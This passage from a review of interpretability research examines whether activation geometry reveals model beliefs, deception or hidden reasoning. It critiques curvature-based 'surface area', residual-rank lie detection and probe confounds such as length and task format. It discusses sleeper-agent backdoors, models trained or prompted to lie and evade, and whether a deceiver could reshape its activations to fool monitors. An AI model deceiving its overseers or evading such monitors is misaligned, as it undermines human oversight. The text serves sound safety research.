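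This process has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same odds for the next digit. The researchers again fitted a linear map, then measured the distance between every pair of beliefs as the network represented them. If the network kept only what it needed to predict the next digit, these distances should follow the differences in next-digit odds. They matched those differences only weakly (R² = 0.31), but closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95). The activations therefore distinguished between beliefs even when their next-digit odds were the same.

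The researchers found this geometry only when they joined the activations from all the layers into one list. No single layer contained all of it. The last layer represented it poorly, which makes sense because that layer has to produce only the next digit and can drop everything else. A monitor that read just the last layer would have missed most of these distinctions. Joining the layers also gives the linear map several times as many numbers to work with, which makes a good fit easier to get, and the paper describes its held-out and shuffling tests for Mess3 but not for this process.

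A recurrent network has to keep such distinctions because its only record of the earlier symbols is a single running summary. A transformer has direct access to those symbols, so it isn't obvious that it should keep the distinctions too. Shai and colleagues suggest that it does so because they will affect some later prediction. They also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts this process perfectly, although its activations don't represent the beliefs linearly. A network can therefore do the task without this particular shape, which matters for the fourth claim, that the shape survives when a model is under pressure to lose it.

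### A perfect picture from directions the network doesn't use

Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses the beliefs they found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the original Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They changed the activation so that the linear map would give a different belief, then checked whether the network's predictions changed to match. With the ordinary map, which reproduced the fractal almost perfectly, the predictions barely changed.

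The reason lies in how ordinary regression assigns weight to each direction in the activations. With an optional penalty on large weights, the formula is

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance of the direction + penalty)

In an invented example, one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and a second has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, the first gets a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 10, although the activations hardly vary along the second. A penalty of 0.1 changes the weights to 0.45 and 0.01. In the Mess3 network, one direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the ordinary map's weight.

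When Emneby and colleagues added a penalty and chose its size by how well the interventions worked, the error after steering fell by a factor of about 110. The map's reading error rose about fortyfold, and the triangle was visibly distorted. The ordinary map also read held-out sequences better, so testing on fresh data wouldn't have revealed that it was a worse guide to what the network does.

The penalised map shows that the network's predictions depend on something close to the belief. However, the researchers intervened on the last activation before the output, in a process where the belief fixes the next-symbol odds, so some direction in that activation had to control the prediction. The Mess3 test can't answer the harder question of whether a network uses distinctions that don't show in its next symbol.

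### Beliefs in real language models

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2, a pretrained language model, long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve and had it predict the next one. After about 100 numbers, its predictions had roughly the right average and spread. The activations formed one curve as the average varied and another as the spread varied. Probes trained to tell nine averages apart were right 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last.

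The researchers then switched the average from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. Llama's predictions soon centred on 700 but stayed too widely spread for about 300 tokens. Its activations moved from one region to the other along a matching path. An ideal observer who assumed that the distribution never changes would have adapted much more slowly. After 250 of the new numbers, its predicted average would be (1,000 × 300 + 250 × 700) / 1,250 = 380. An observer who expected occasional switches would adapt faster. The ideal belief therefore depends on what the observer assumes about the process, even for a list of numbers.

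Sarfati and colleagues' study shows that a real model represents its uncertainty in an orderly shape. Steering along the curve changed the predicted average and distorted the spread less than steering in a straight line did. They also found that the output probabilities mirror the geometry of the activations, so a reader could get the same beliefs from the output. The study therefore doesn't repeat the Random-Random-XOR result.

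In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) returned to hidden Markov models. They put sequences generated by these models in the prompt of Qwen3-1.7B, which had not been trained on them, and recovered a noisy version of the fractal. In one process, a probe could read the belief from the first few layers, but replacing the entire activation in those layers with one from another sequence didn't change the prediction. Replacing it in later layers did. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences less well, a probe could read the belief, but no such replacement changed the prediction.

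Dai and colleagues conclude that the models don't update a belief one symbol at a time. The models' predictions look more like those of a simple formula applied to the last few symbols. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues had already found, in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), that attention heads in networks trained on hidden Markov models carry out a partial version of Bayesian updating in parallel. So finding the geometry of belief states in a model's activations is only weak evidence about the steps that produced it.

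Ordinary prose is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known one. While a language model wrote text, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, switching about every 20 tokens to a neighbouring direction on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the text alone. A probe on the new model's activations identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up and 12.5% for guessing. The R² for the full belief was 0.49, compared with 0.41 for a control model trained on text in which the direction had changed at random. Most of the signal therefore came from recognising the current direction in recent text, and only a little came from knowing which direction tends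 to follow. Jerpelea didn't test whether the model uses the belief.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) used real stories with no planted variable. After each sentence, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was, then trained probes to predict the ratings from activations recorded while the model was only reading. The typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering the activations changed the ratings, and steering towards sadness also raised anger, which lies close to sadness in the geometry. But because the probes were trained on the model's own ratings, they would learn to predict false ratings if a model gave them.

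### Looking for a shape without knowing the process

Shai and colleagues could calculate the fractal before they looked for it because they had written the process themselves. They acknowledge that this becomes impractical for larger processes, and that for natural language the full set of beliefs would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. Networks may get around this limit by representing parts of the problem separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on five independent hidden processes combined into one stream of tokens. A joint belief about all five would vary in 242 dimensions, but the network used about ten, with a separate subspace for each process. This separation would make each belief easier to read if somebody knew which processes to look for.

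Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find these geometries without that knowledge. The method groups related features in Gemma-2-9B and checks whether their combined activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. In five of the 13 candidates it found, the position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, and none of three random groups passed this test. The steering results were much less convincing. The best candidate scored 0.419, but a random group scored 0.358, and most other candidates scored no higher than that.

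Levinson presents the five as preliminary because they can't be checked without known hidden states. The test looks for beliefs that help predict the next token, so it could easily miss distinctions that the next token doesn't reveal, like those in Random-Random-XOR. The choice of a triangle is also an assumption, since *Simplex Progress Report July 2025* (2025) describes networks whose beliefs fill other convex shapes because their training data came from a more general kind of process.

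Belief states, like character counts, are a normal part of predicting text, so a monitor would need to find a particular belief, such as that the model's supervisor is watching. Calculating in advance what shape that belief should have would require writing down the hidden states of an open-ended conversation and the probabilities of moving between them, which nobody can do.

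## A direct attempt: detecting deception from the curvature of internal paths

To find a particular belief in a model's activations, a researcher has to know roughly what shape to look for. Rob Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, tried to avoid this requirement by measuring how far a model's activations move from layer to layer and how sharply they turn, then testing whether the total differs between open and evasive answers. A monitor built on this measure would flag unusually long or bent internal paths, so its designers wouldn't need to know what the model was concealing.

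### Why a path might give deception away

Manson starts from Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, which linear probes caught more than 99% of the time. The Anthropic researchers warned that the signal might be a by-product of how they had inserted the behaviour. Manson adds that training a model to react to a simple trigger, such as a year in the prompt, could easily push its activations to opposite sides of a flat boundary, but deception that develops gradually over a conversation might leave no such boundary. He argues that this kind of deception would still require elaborate reasoning, which has to take a complicated path through the activations. A model might therefore, he concludes, learn to remove whatever a probe detects and still be unable to straighten its path.

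This assumes that deceiving takes more elaborate reasoning than being honest, which often isn't true. Lying by saying "I don't remember" can take almost no reasoning, while honestly explaining a tax rule can take a lot.

The argument also assumes that more demanding content produces a longer or more bent path, an assumption whose evidence comes from an earlier paper. In *Curved Inference*, Manson (2025) gave two small open models, Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b, 20 sets of short prompts that differed in a few words. One prompt advised the reader to practise a presentation "repeatedly", and the variants replaced that word with "nervously" or "desperately". In LLaMA, the strongly negative variants raised the average curvature from 0.0743 to 0.0750, an increase of less than 1%. Strongly positive wording changed LLaMA's curvature more than moderately positive wording did. The difference between strong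 and moderate wording could easily have been chance for negative wording in LLaMA and for both kinds in Gemma. Manson acknowledges that he didn't try synonyms, scrambled prompts or a model with random weights, so swapping almost any word for another might have had a similar effect.

### Semantic surface area

For the deception study, Manson followed each token's activation through the network and recorded it after every attention step and every feed-forward step. LLaMA3.2-3b has 28 layers, which gives each token a path of 56 steps. Gemma3-1b has 26 layers and 52 steps. His measure, semantic surface area, is

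surface area = sum over all steps of (step length + γ × curvature)

where γ sets how much the curvature counts. He used a γ of 1 throughout. Despite the name, this isn't an area in the ordinary sense, only a total of length and bending.

The curvature at a point depends on the points just before and after it. If these three points are x₀, x₁ and x₂, and the steps count as equally spaced, then

v = (x₂ − x₀) / 2

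a = x₂ − 2x₁ + x₀

curvature = √(|a|²|v|² − (a·v)²) / |v|³

Here v is the velocity and a is the acceleration. Only the part of the acceleration at right angles to the velocity contributes to the curvature, so a path that speeds up along a straight line has none.

For example, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) has a length of 2 in ordinary distance. At the corner, v is (0.5, 0.5) and a is (−1, 1), so |v|² is 0.5, |a|² is 2 and v · a is 0. The curvature is √(2 × 0.5) / 0.354 = 2.83, and the surface area is 2 + 2.83 = 4.83. A straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 0) has the same length and no curvature, so its surface area is 2.

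The balance between the two terms depends on the path's scale. If the right-angled path were ten times as large, its length would be 20 but its curvature only 0.283, because a larger corner bends more gently. Gemma's average curvature in the earlier paper was about 0.00004. At that rate, a response of 100 tokens would accumulate about 0.2 of curvature over its 5,200 steps, while Gemma's surface areas are around 10,000. The later study's finer steps change the curvature somewhat, but curvature would have to rise about 500-fold to reach 1% of the total. So in Gemma, the measure is almost certainly just the distance travelled. Curvature is much larger in LLaMA and may matter more there.

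Manson also measures each change in the activation by how much it changes the token scores, rather than by ordinary distance. He multiplies the change by the output matrix and takes the length of the result. Suppose a model had activations with two entries, a vocabulary of two tokens, and an output matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.1). A step of (1, 0) would change the scores by (3, 0) and have length 3. A step of (0, 1) would move the activation just as far, but it would change the scores by (0, 0.1) and have length 0.1.

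The measure ignores movement that has no bearing on what the model might output. This is an advantage in general, but it is also the measure's main weakness for detecting hidden reasoning. Shai and colleagues' network represented beliefs differently even when they gave the same odds for the next symbol, and a distance based on output scores could rate such beliefs as nearly identical. A model can store an intermediate result in directions that barely affect the scores but that later layers still use. The surface area gives little weight to this kind of computation, which a monitor would most want to find.

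### Five scripts for one conversation

Every prompt in the study ended with the same question from a user, about whether the assistant should disclose a recommendation it had made earlier. Before the question came a simulated message from the assistant, including lines marked "Thought:" that stood for its private reasoning. Manson wrote five versions:

- honest, with full disclosure;
- strategic, with partial disclosure and an eye to risk;
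- persuasive, with more attention to framing than to disclosure;
- deceptive, which avoids the earlier recommendation by changing the subject;
- malicious, which actively suppresses it.

Manson generated 100 responses to each version from each model. Three other language models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o Mini) rated the transparency of each visible response as high, medium or low, and classified the response as explanatory, evasive or manipulative. He used the majority vote, then repeated the analysis on only the responses where all three raters agreed on both labels. There were 201 of these among LLaMA's 500 responses and 293 among Gemma's.

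For LLaMA, the average surface areas in this smaller set were as follows, with the number of responses in brackets. Manson gives no averages for the persuasive prompt.

| Prompt | Low transparency | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,418 (21) | 3,056 (4) | 2,490 (9) |
| Strategic | 1,269 (33) | 5,299 (2) | 2,235 (4) |
| Deceptive | 1,276 (40) | 2,971 (5) | 2,396 (2) |
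| Malicious | 1,220 (39) | 4,228 (2) | 2,400 (9) |

The differences are large, and in all four rows the p-value (the chance of a difference at least this big if the labels didn't matter) is close to 0.001 or below. LLaMA's activations clearly vary in some way with the kind of answer it gives.

But the less transparent answers have smaller areas, when they should have larger ones if deception takes extra work and extra work lengthens the path. Manson notes that explanatory responses score higher than evasive ones and treats the consistency of this pattern as support for his theory, without explaining why it conflicts with his initial argument. The reading most favourable to him is that hedging takes the most effort, since the medium group scores highest in every row. However, those four medium groups contain only 13 responses in total.

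Gemma's results can't settle the question, because all 61 of its responses to the deceptive prompt in the smaller set were labelled low in transparency and evasive, leaving no differently labelled responses to compare. Its responses to the honest prompt were hardly more open, with 60 of 63 labelled low in transparency. Manson sees this uniformity as a sign that the prompts worked as designed, but the honest prompt was meant to produce honest disclosure and failed to do so in 95% of responses.

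### The text already gives the answer away

The three raters assigned the labels by reading the text, so a monitor that reads the output can already detect whatever the surface area predicts about transparency. To show that geometry can reveal something hidden, Manson would need answers with similar text that differ in what the model is withholding.

His published averages allow a rough version of that comparison. Among answers that all three raters labelled low in transparency, some followed scripted thoughts about honest disclosure and others followed scripted thoughts about concealment. In Gemma, the average area was 10,805 after the honest script, 9,769 after the deceptive one and 10,636 after the malicious one, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. In LLaMA, the averages were 1,418, 1,276 and 1,220. LLaMA's honest and malicious averages seem to differ, but the malicious script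 again has the smaller area, and the wording of the scripts could explain the difference.

The thoughts weren't hidden reasoning either. Manson wrote them into the prompt, so the models didn't produce them, and anyone with access to the prompt could read them. He also ran his tests separately for each script, so every response within a test followed the same thoughts. Any difference in area therefore has to come from the responses, which differ in their visible words.

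The claim that geometry works where linear probes fail is also untested, because Manson didn't train a probe for comparison, though he could have used the same activations and labels. A probe would probably do well, since an answer that admits an earlier recommendation uses different words from one that changes the subject, and activations contain a lot of information about words.

The labels are not very reliable either. On transparency, the raters' Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.31 for Gemma and 0.36 for LLaMA. Any two raters agreed on 79% of Gemma's responses, but when nearly every answer is evasive, raters would often agree by chance. Manson describes the agreement as good in his discussion of limitations but rates the figure for Gemma as poor in his appendix.

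### Length, and three responses against sixty

Longer responses have more tokens, so their paths have more steps to add up. An answer that discloses and explains is probably longer than one that dodges the question, so length alone could produce the pattern in LLaMA. Manson says he normalised surface area by response length to prevent this. But he mentions it only in his discussion of limitations, and neither the methods nor the statistical appendix gives a formula. Elsewhere he suggests that differences in token count may help explain why Gemma's areas are 6.7 times LLaMA's, which would make little sense if he had already divided by the number of tokens.

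The wrong correction for length can itself create a difference between responses. He recorded activations at all token positions, which may include the prompt. Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens and every token contributes 20 to the total. If he divided the whole total by the response length alone, a 50-token response would score 250 × 20 / 50 = 100 and a 100-token response would score 300 × 20 / 100 = 60, although their paths were equally long per token. Dividing by the number of all tokens would give both a score of 20.

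One of Manson's results suggests that response length may still affect the totals. In the later paper, total step length and total curvature each correlate above 0.99 with surface area, so their correlation with each other must be above 0.96. In the earlier paper, he found the opposite, a correlation of −0.89 between the two in LLaMA and −0.56 in Gemma, which he interpreted as a trade-off between moving far and turning sharply. The prompts and sampling differed, so the reversal may have another cause, but two sums over the same steps will rise together if some responses have more steps.

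Manson's main methodological claim is that noisy labels concealed a geometric signal in Gemma's responses to the honest prompt. Across all 100 responses, surface area showed no relationship with transparency (p = 0.555). When he kept only the 63 on which the raters agreed, the p-value fell to 0.048.

This result compares 60 responses labelled low with three labelled medium. The test on response type gives exactly the same p-value, evidently because the same three responses stand apart under both labels, so it adds no independent evidence. Manson counts 20 main tests in his design and didn't correct for their number. If surface area had no relationship with the labels and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A standard correction would require a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Most of LLaMA's results fall below that threshold,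 but only one of Gemma's does, for transparency after the strategic prompt. Stricter labels didn't always lower the p-value, which rose from about 0.25 to 0.79 for Gemma's malicious prompt.

### Manson's defence

Manson anticipates several of these objections. He calls the raters' labels a proxy for human judgement and says that requiring raters to agree may select the most clear-cut cases. He describes the work as exploratory and says he preferred to report effect sizes because strict corrections might hide real patterns. That approach is reasonable for a new measure, and LLaMA's differences are too large and consistent to dismiss as noise. He also accepts that two small models and a handful of prompts can't show how frontier models behave.

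Most importantly, he concedes that he doesn't try to validate deception as an outcome. He presents surface area as a description of how a model constructs meaning, and says only that it varies with the type of response. Most of the criticism doesn't apply to this narrower claim, but the claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where he concludes that geometry alone can reveal deceptive or strategic reasoning.

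In an October social media post, Manson (2025) also called Anthropic's line-breaking study "striking convergent evidence" for his approach. That study shows that geometry can matter to a computation, but it measures a different kind of curve. Its curve connects the average representations of different character counts at one layer, while Manson's follows a single token across layers. Manson also didn't test his curves with interventions like the edits to Haiku's count.

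No independent replication of the deception study seems to exist, perhaps partly because the paper, dated July 2025, reached arXiv only in August 2026. The closest test is in *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026), which cites Manson's earlier paper. Damirchi and colleagues tested whether several simple measures of the path through the layers, including its length, its curvature and the size of each step, could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, step size worked best, but no measure consistently matched the model's own accuracy. The results on Qwen2.5-14B were even less consistent.

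Damirchi and colleagues then trained a small neural network on the full sequence of changes between layers. After training on one set of science questions, it averaged 79.3% accuracy on eight other datasets, compared with 70.5% for a linear probe. A version that ignored the order of the changes reached 73.2%. So the path seems to contain useful information that a single layer doesn't, but reducing it to one number, such as length, loses much of that information. The network also needs labelled examples, which Manson had hoped to avoid, and it detects whether an answer is correct, which isn't the same as whether the model is being honest.

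### Counting directions instead of measuring bends

Another attempt to detect lies by geometry got a result in the opposite direction. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, put the activations of a sequence into a table with one row per token and measured how much of the table lies outside its eight strongest directions:

residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values)

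A singular value measures how far the activations in the table spread in one direction, so a high residual rank means that they spread over many directions. Nyoma asked three small chat models to play a character in a story where a known fact was false. In every pair of answers to the same question, the lie had a higher residual rank than the honest answer. The averages were 0.279 for lies and 0.198 for honest answers across 40 pairs from Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.300 and 0.117 across 34 pairs from Phi-3-mini.

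Nyoma also tried to distinguish lying from being wrong. One copy of GPT-2 learned to give wrong answers after a trigger word and correct answers otherwise. Another copy learned only wrong answers, so in Nyoma's view it had no correct answer to hide. The triggered lies scored 0.165, compared with 0.077 for the copy that learned only wrong answers and 0.076 for honest answers. Nyoma concludes that the measure detects a conflict between a model's knowledge and its output.

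This is a better design than comparing evasive answers with open ones, but as Nyoma describes the prompts, only those for the triggered lies contained the trigger word. That extra word could affect the score because the measure is very sensitive to length in short texts. Eight or fewer tokens always score zero. If every token pointed in its own direction with equal strength, nine tokens would score 1 − 8/9 = 0.11 and eleven would score 1 − 8/11 = 0.27.

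Nyoma did check length in one of the chat models, by adding the word "Note:" to the honest prompts until they had as many tokens as the lying prompts. The honest score rose from 0.160 to 0.179, still well below 0.238 for the lies, and the lie scored higher in all 20 pairs, so length alone doesn't explain the gap. But residual rank measures variety, and instructions for playing a character add much more of it than a repeated word does.

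A bluffing game gives a fairer comparison. Nyoma told the models either to mislead an opponent or to help a teammate, in prompts of nearly equal length, and let them invent their own lies. The lies again had a higher residual rank in every pair, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 for Phi-3-mini. But the lies and the true answers still came from different instructions, so the instruction itself could have shifted the score. Phi-3-mini lied about only 11 of 35 facts. Any true answers it gave when told to mislead would be a useful control, because a high residual rank in those answers would suggest that the score reflects the instruction rather than the lie. Nyoma doesn't report their scores.

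### Other reasons for a path to bend

Any detector of this kind also has to distinguish deception from ordinary difficulty. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) compared several kinds of prompt in three small models. In GPT-2, the path across layers turned by an average of 0.78 radians (about 45 degrees) per step for reasoning prompts and 0.31 radians (about 18 degrees) for simple changes of wording. Ranking the prompt types by path length gave a similar order. With random embeddings, the difference in curvature nearly disappeared, so the difference depends on what the model has learned. Difficulty could explain Manson's results without deception, because an answer that sets out its reasons may take more processing than one that changes the subject. Nyoma's measure has a similar problem. In the smallest chat model, honest mistakes about unfamiliar facts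 scored 0.208, above the 0.176 for honest correct answers.

Uncertainty is another possible cause. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* measured the path from one token to the next in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, and found that its curvature is correlated with how uncertain the model is about its next token. When the researchers changed the curvature by pushing activations along the path, the uncertainty changed too, while pushes in unrelated directions had no effect. This is causal evidence, which Manson lacks, that a path's shape affects uncertainty, but honest and dishonest models can both be uncertain.

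The same researchers also trained models to keep these paths straighter. The models became slightly less uncertain and predicted text as well as before. The result may not carry over to Manson's paths, which run across layers rather than tokens, but it counts against the idea that a model can't change the shape of its computation without some loss. Manson acknowledges that a sophisticated deceiver might learn to keep its geometry consistent. Nyoma found that telling a model to make its lies sound natural didn't lower their residual rank, but a model may not be able to control its activations just because it is told to. Training acts on activations directly, and Nyoma leaves open whether a model trained to reduce its residual rank could still lie.

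## When the signal was text length or question format

Manson's surface area and Nyoma's residual rank both change with text length, so it's hard to attribute differences in either one to deception. Other researchers have measured the geometry of reasoning that a model writes out or reads in full. Because this reasoning is visible, they can check against the text whether a geometric measure changes with the reasoning or with something simpler, like the number of tokens.

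### What geometry shows about written reasoning

If activations follow the logic of an argument, two arguments with the same logic should trace similar paths even on different topics. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Geometry of Reasoning* with 30 logical skeletons of 8 to 16 steps. GPT-5 wrote each one on 20 topics and in four languages, so the same chain of deductions might be about the weather in German or sports in Chinese. The models under study only read these texts. Zhou and colleagues averaged the final-layer activations within each step to get one point per step, then measured how sharply the path turned at each point. In Qwen3-0.6B, the curvatures of texts with the same logic had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.11 for texts on the same topic.

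Combining every logic with every topic is a good design because it keeps an effect of topic from being mistaken for an effect of logic. But versions of one skeleton probably share more than their logic. If the fourth step is a long "if ... then" sentence in one version, it is likely to be long in the others, and sentence length may affect the curvature. Shuffling the steps reduced the correlation to 0.02, but it would also break up a shared pattern of sentence lengths.

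In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B write its own solutions to school maths problems in numbered steps, and recorded the activation just before each "Step" marker. Activations for different step numbers lay in separate regions. Right and wrong solutions followed similar paths through the early steps but diverged near the end. Before the model wrote its answer, a classifier trained on the late activations and how they changed could predict whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. When the model solved the same kind of problem without a set format, the classifier's AUROC was only 0.60, so much of what it had learned depended on the format.

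Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked at when a result becomes easy to separate. They gave Ministral 3 8B nested true-or-false expressions, which it worked through one operation at a time. For each operation, they compared the activations from expressions where its result was true with those where it was false, and computed

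capacity = 2 / (smallest number of random dimensions in which a flat boundary still separates the two groups)

Capacity would be 0.5 if the groups stayed separable in four random dimensions, and 0.1 if they needed 20. Capacity for an operation rose just before the model wrote the result, dropped soon afterwards, and rose again when a later operation used that result. The second rise also happened when the model had to write asterisks in place of the logic, so it doesn't depend on the model writing out the earlier result.

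An ordinary probe could still read the result with over 90% accuracy during the next two operations, when capacity had fallen almost to its baseline. Chun and colleagues interpret this as the difference between information a model is storing and information it has ready for use. The evidence for this interpretation is mostly timing, but it is another reason not to treat a successful probe as a sign of reasoning in progress.

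### Longer answers take different paths

Suppose each token moves a model's activation by 3 units. A 100-token answer then has a path length of 300 units and a 200-token answer 600, while the average stays at 3 units per token. If harder questions get longer answers, total path length will rise with difficulty even though the model processes each token the same way.

Dividing by the number of tokens corrects a simple total like this one, but it doesn't correct a measure such as directness, which is the distance between the two ends of a path divided by the length of the path. If an activation moves in random directions in steps of length 1, it will typically be about 10 units from where it started after 100 steps and about 20 units after 400, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. Its directness falls from 10/100 = 0.1 to 20/400 = 0.05, even though it moves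 in the same way throughout.

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) found in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* that this effect can reverse a study's conclusion. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether any combination of true and false values meets a set of conditions). They compared six reasoning-trained models with similar models without that training, and estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it. They traced each path from token to token at a fixed layer, recording one activation every ten tokens.

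On the programming problems, the reasoning-trained models took less direct paths when the problem was harder, with a median correlation of −0.73. Gjølbye and colleagues then fitted, for each model and layer,

directness = a + b × log(number of tokens) + remainder

and correlated the remainder with difficulty. If the fitted curve gives 0.05 for an answer of 2,000 tokens and the actual directness is 0.06, the remainder is +0.01, so that path is more direct than its length would suggest. After this correction, the median correlation changed from −0.73 to +0.41. For their length, answers to harder problems were more direct.

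| Problems | Reasoning-trained models, corrected | Comparison models, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The reasoning-trained and comparison models differ clearly only on programming. The difference is small on mathematics, and both kinds of model show the same pattern on satisfiability, so that pattern can't be a sign of reasoning training. A second measure, how much the curvature varies along the path, gave a similar result. On programming, its corrected correlation with difficulty was −0.52 for the reasoning-trained models and near zero for the comparison models. On satisfiability, it was −0.07 for both.

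The corrected results are less certain than the finding that length distorts the raw ones. Gjølbye and colleagues tried three other corrections, and the gap between the two kinds of model on programming remained, but its size varied. When they compared answers within bands of similar length, models that had scored high on directness under the main correction tended to score low (rank correlation −0.62). This disagreement matters because this method makes the fewest assumptions about the shape of the curve. Model rankings on curvature were more consistent, but the median curvature for reasoning-trained models on programming ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across the four methods.

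The paths may also just reflect what the models write. On programming problems, the pattern was stronger where the written reasoning changed strategy or expressed uncertainty. Pushing activations along the direction that encodes difficulty didn't consistently change the geometry, so the cause of the geometry remains unknown.

### How many dimensions does a hard question need?

The same problem affects counts of dimensions. In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) counted how many perpendicular directions are needed to account for 95% of the variation in activations over a response. They used 43 of the easiest and 43 of the hardest questions in a maths test set. In Qwen2.5-7B, the count averaged 285 for responses to the hard questions and 155 for responses to the easy ones, and it distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.96.

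A longer response can fill more dimensions, and hard questions usually get longer responses. The main analysis doesn't adjust for length. Masoomi and colleagues found nearly the same AUROC using only the first 20% of each response, but that is 200 tokens of a 1,000-token response and 60 of a 300-token one, so longer responses still contribute more tokens. Gjølbye and colleagues tested a very similar count. In reasoning-trained models, correcting for length reduced its correlation with difficulty from +0.65 to +0.18 on programming and from +0.58 to zero on satisfiability.

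Masoomi and colleagues also predicted whether an answer would be correct, this time from the position and speed of the activations. They repeated the test using exactly 64 tokens of every response, which rules out length as the explanation, and the AUROC was still 0.84 for the 7B model. However, that model solved 96% of the easy questions and only 48% of the hard ones, so a classifier that used only the easy or hard label would score about 0.80. Most of the signal could therefore come from recognising hard questions, which requires no information about how the reasoning is going.

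### Three types of reasoning, or three test sets

Question format can mislead a probe even more completely. Deduction draws a conclusion that must follow from the premises, induction generalises from examples, and abduction picks the best explanation for something. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B represents these three types of reasoning differently. They took 250 questions for each type from existing test sets, using LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction.

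The first results seemed to show that the model represented deduction, induction and abduction differently. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The activations for the three types hardly overlapped, and their intrinsic dimensions were 20.6 for deduction, 28.5 for induction and 33.6 for abduction.

But each type came from its own test set, so the deductive questions were exactly the LogiQA questions. The test sets differ in vocabulary and subject, and αNLI offers two possible answers while the others offer four. A probe trained to identify the test set also scored 100%.

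Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the format from the activations. They used regression to predict each activation from the test set, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

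That conclusion goes too far, because this control would have given much the same result whatever the probe had detected. Suppose one entry in the activation averaged 2 for deduction, 5 for induction and 9 for abduction because the model reasoned in three different ways. These averages can be predicted from the test set alone, and subtracting the predictions leaves all three groups with an average of zero. A linear probe of this kind relies on differences between group averages, so it would drop to chance here too. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the control may remove genuine signal, and suggest that future work remove only the effects of the number of options and the response length.

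The study shows that perfect accuracy and neat clusters are no evidence of three types of reasoning when each type has its own test set. It doesn't identify which difference between the test sets the probe used. The number of options can't be the whole explanation, since the probe still separated LogiQA and ARC almost perfectly, and both offer four options. A classifier that saw only the number of options scored 33.3%, which is oddly low. Only abduction questions have two options, so it could have reached 67% by identifying those and guessing between the other two types.

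Sahoo and colleagues also pushed activations from the average for one type towards the average for another, on up to 15 questions that the model had got wrong. This corrected 40% of them, while random pushes of the same size corrected 31.7%. The difference was not significant, but a test this small could easily miss a real effect.

Control tasks, a common safeguard, would not have caught the format problem. In a control task, researchers give the activations arbitrary labels and train the probe again. If it still scores well, it can learn almost any set of labels, so its success on the real ones means little. Chun and colleagues cite work by Hewitt and Liang, among others, in which probes scored highly on such tasks. Sahoo and colleagues ran a related test, comparing the probe's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on 5,000 random permutations of them. Accuracy was much higher on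 the real labels. But shuffling the labels also breaks their link to the test sets, so the result only shows that the activations contain something that correlates with the labels, which could be format alone.

### The Hidden CoT Detection Score

Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, rely mostly on a model's behaviour instead of its geometry. They give the model each question with three different prompts. One asks for step-by-step reasoning, one demands only the answer, and a neutral one adds no instructions about reasoning. They describe each response by six features:

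- the model's average uncertainty about the next token;
- whether that uncertainty rises or falls over the response;
- the time taken per token;
- how often the answer stays the same when the question is reworded;
- how much accuracy drops after an irrelevant sentence about a barking dog;
- how much more accuracy drops when the researchers suppress activations at apparently important steps than at other steps.

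After putting the features on a common scale, they treat each response as a point in six dimensions and compute

score = distance from neutral to answer-only − distance from neutral to step-by-step

If these distances are 3 and 1, the score is +2, which means the neutral response resembles step-by-step reasoning more than a direct answer.

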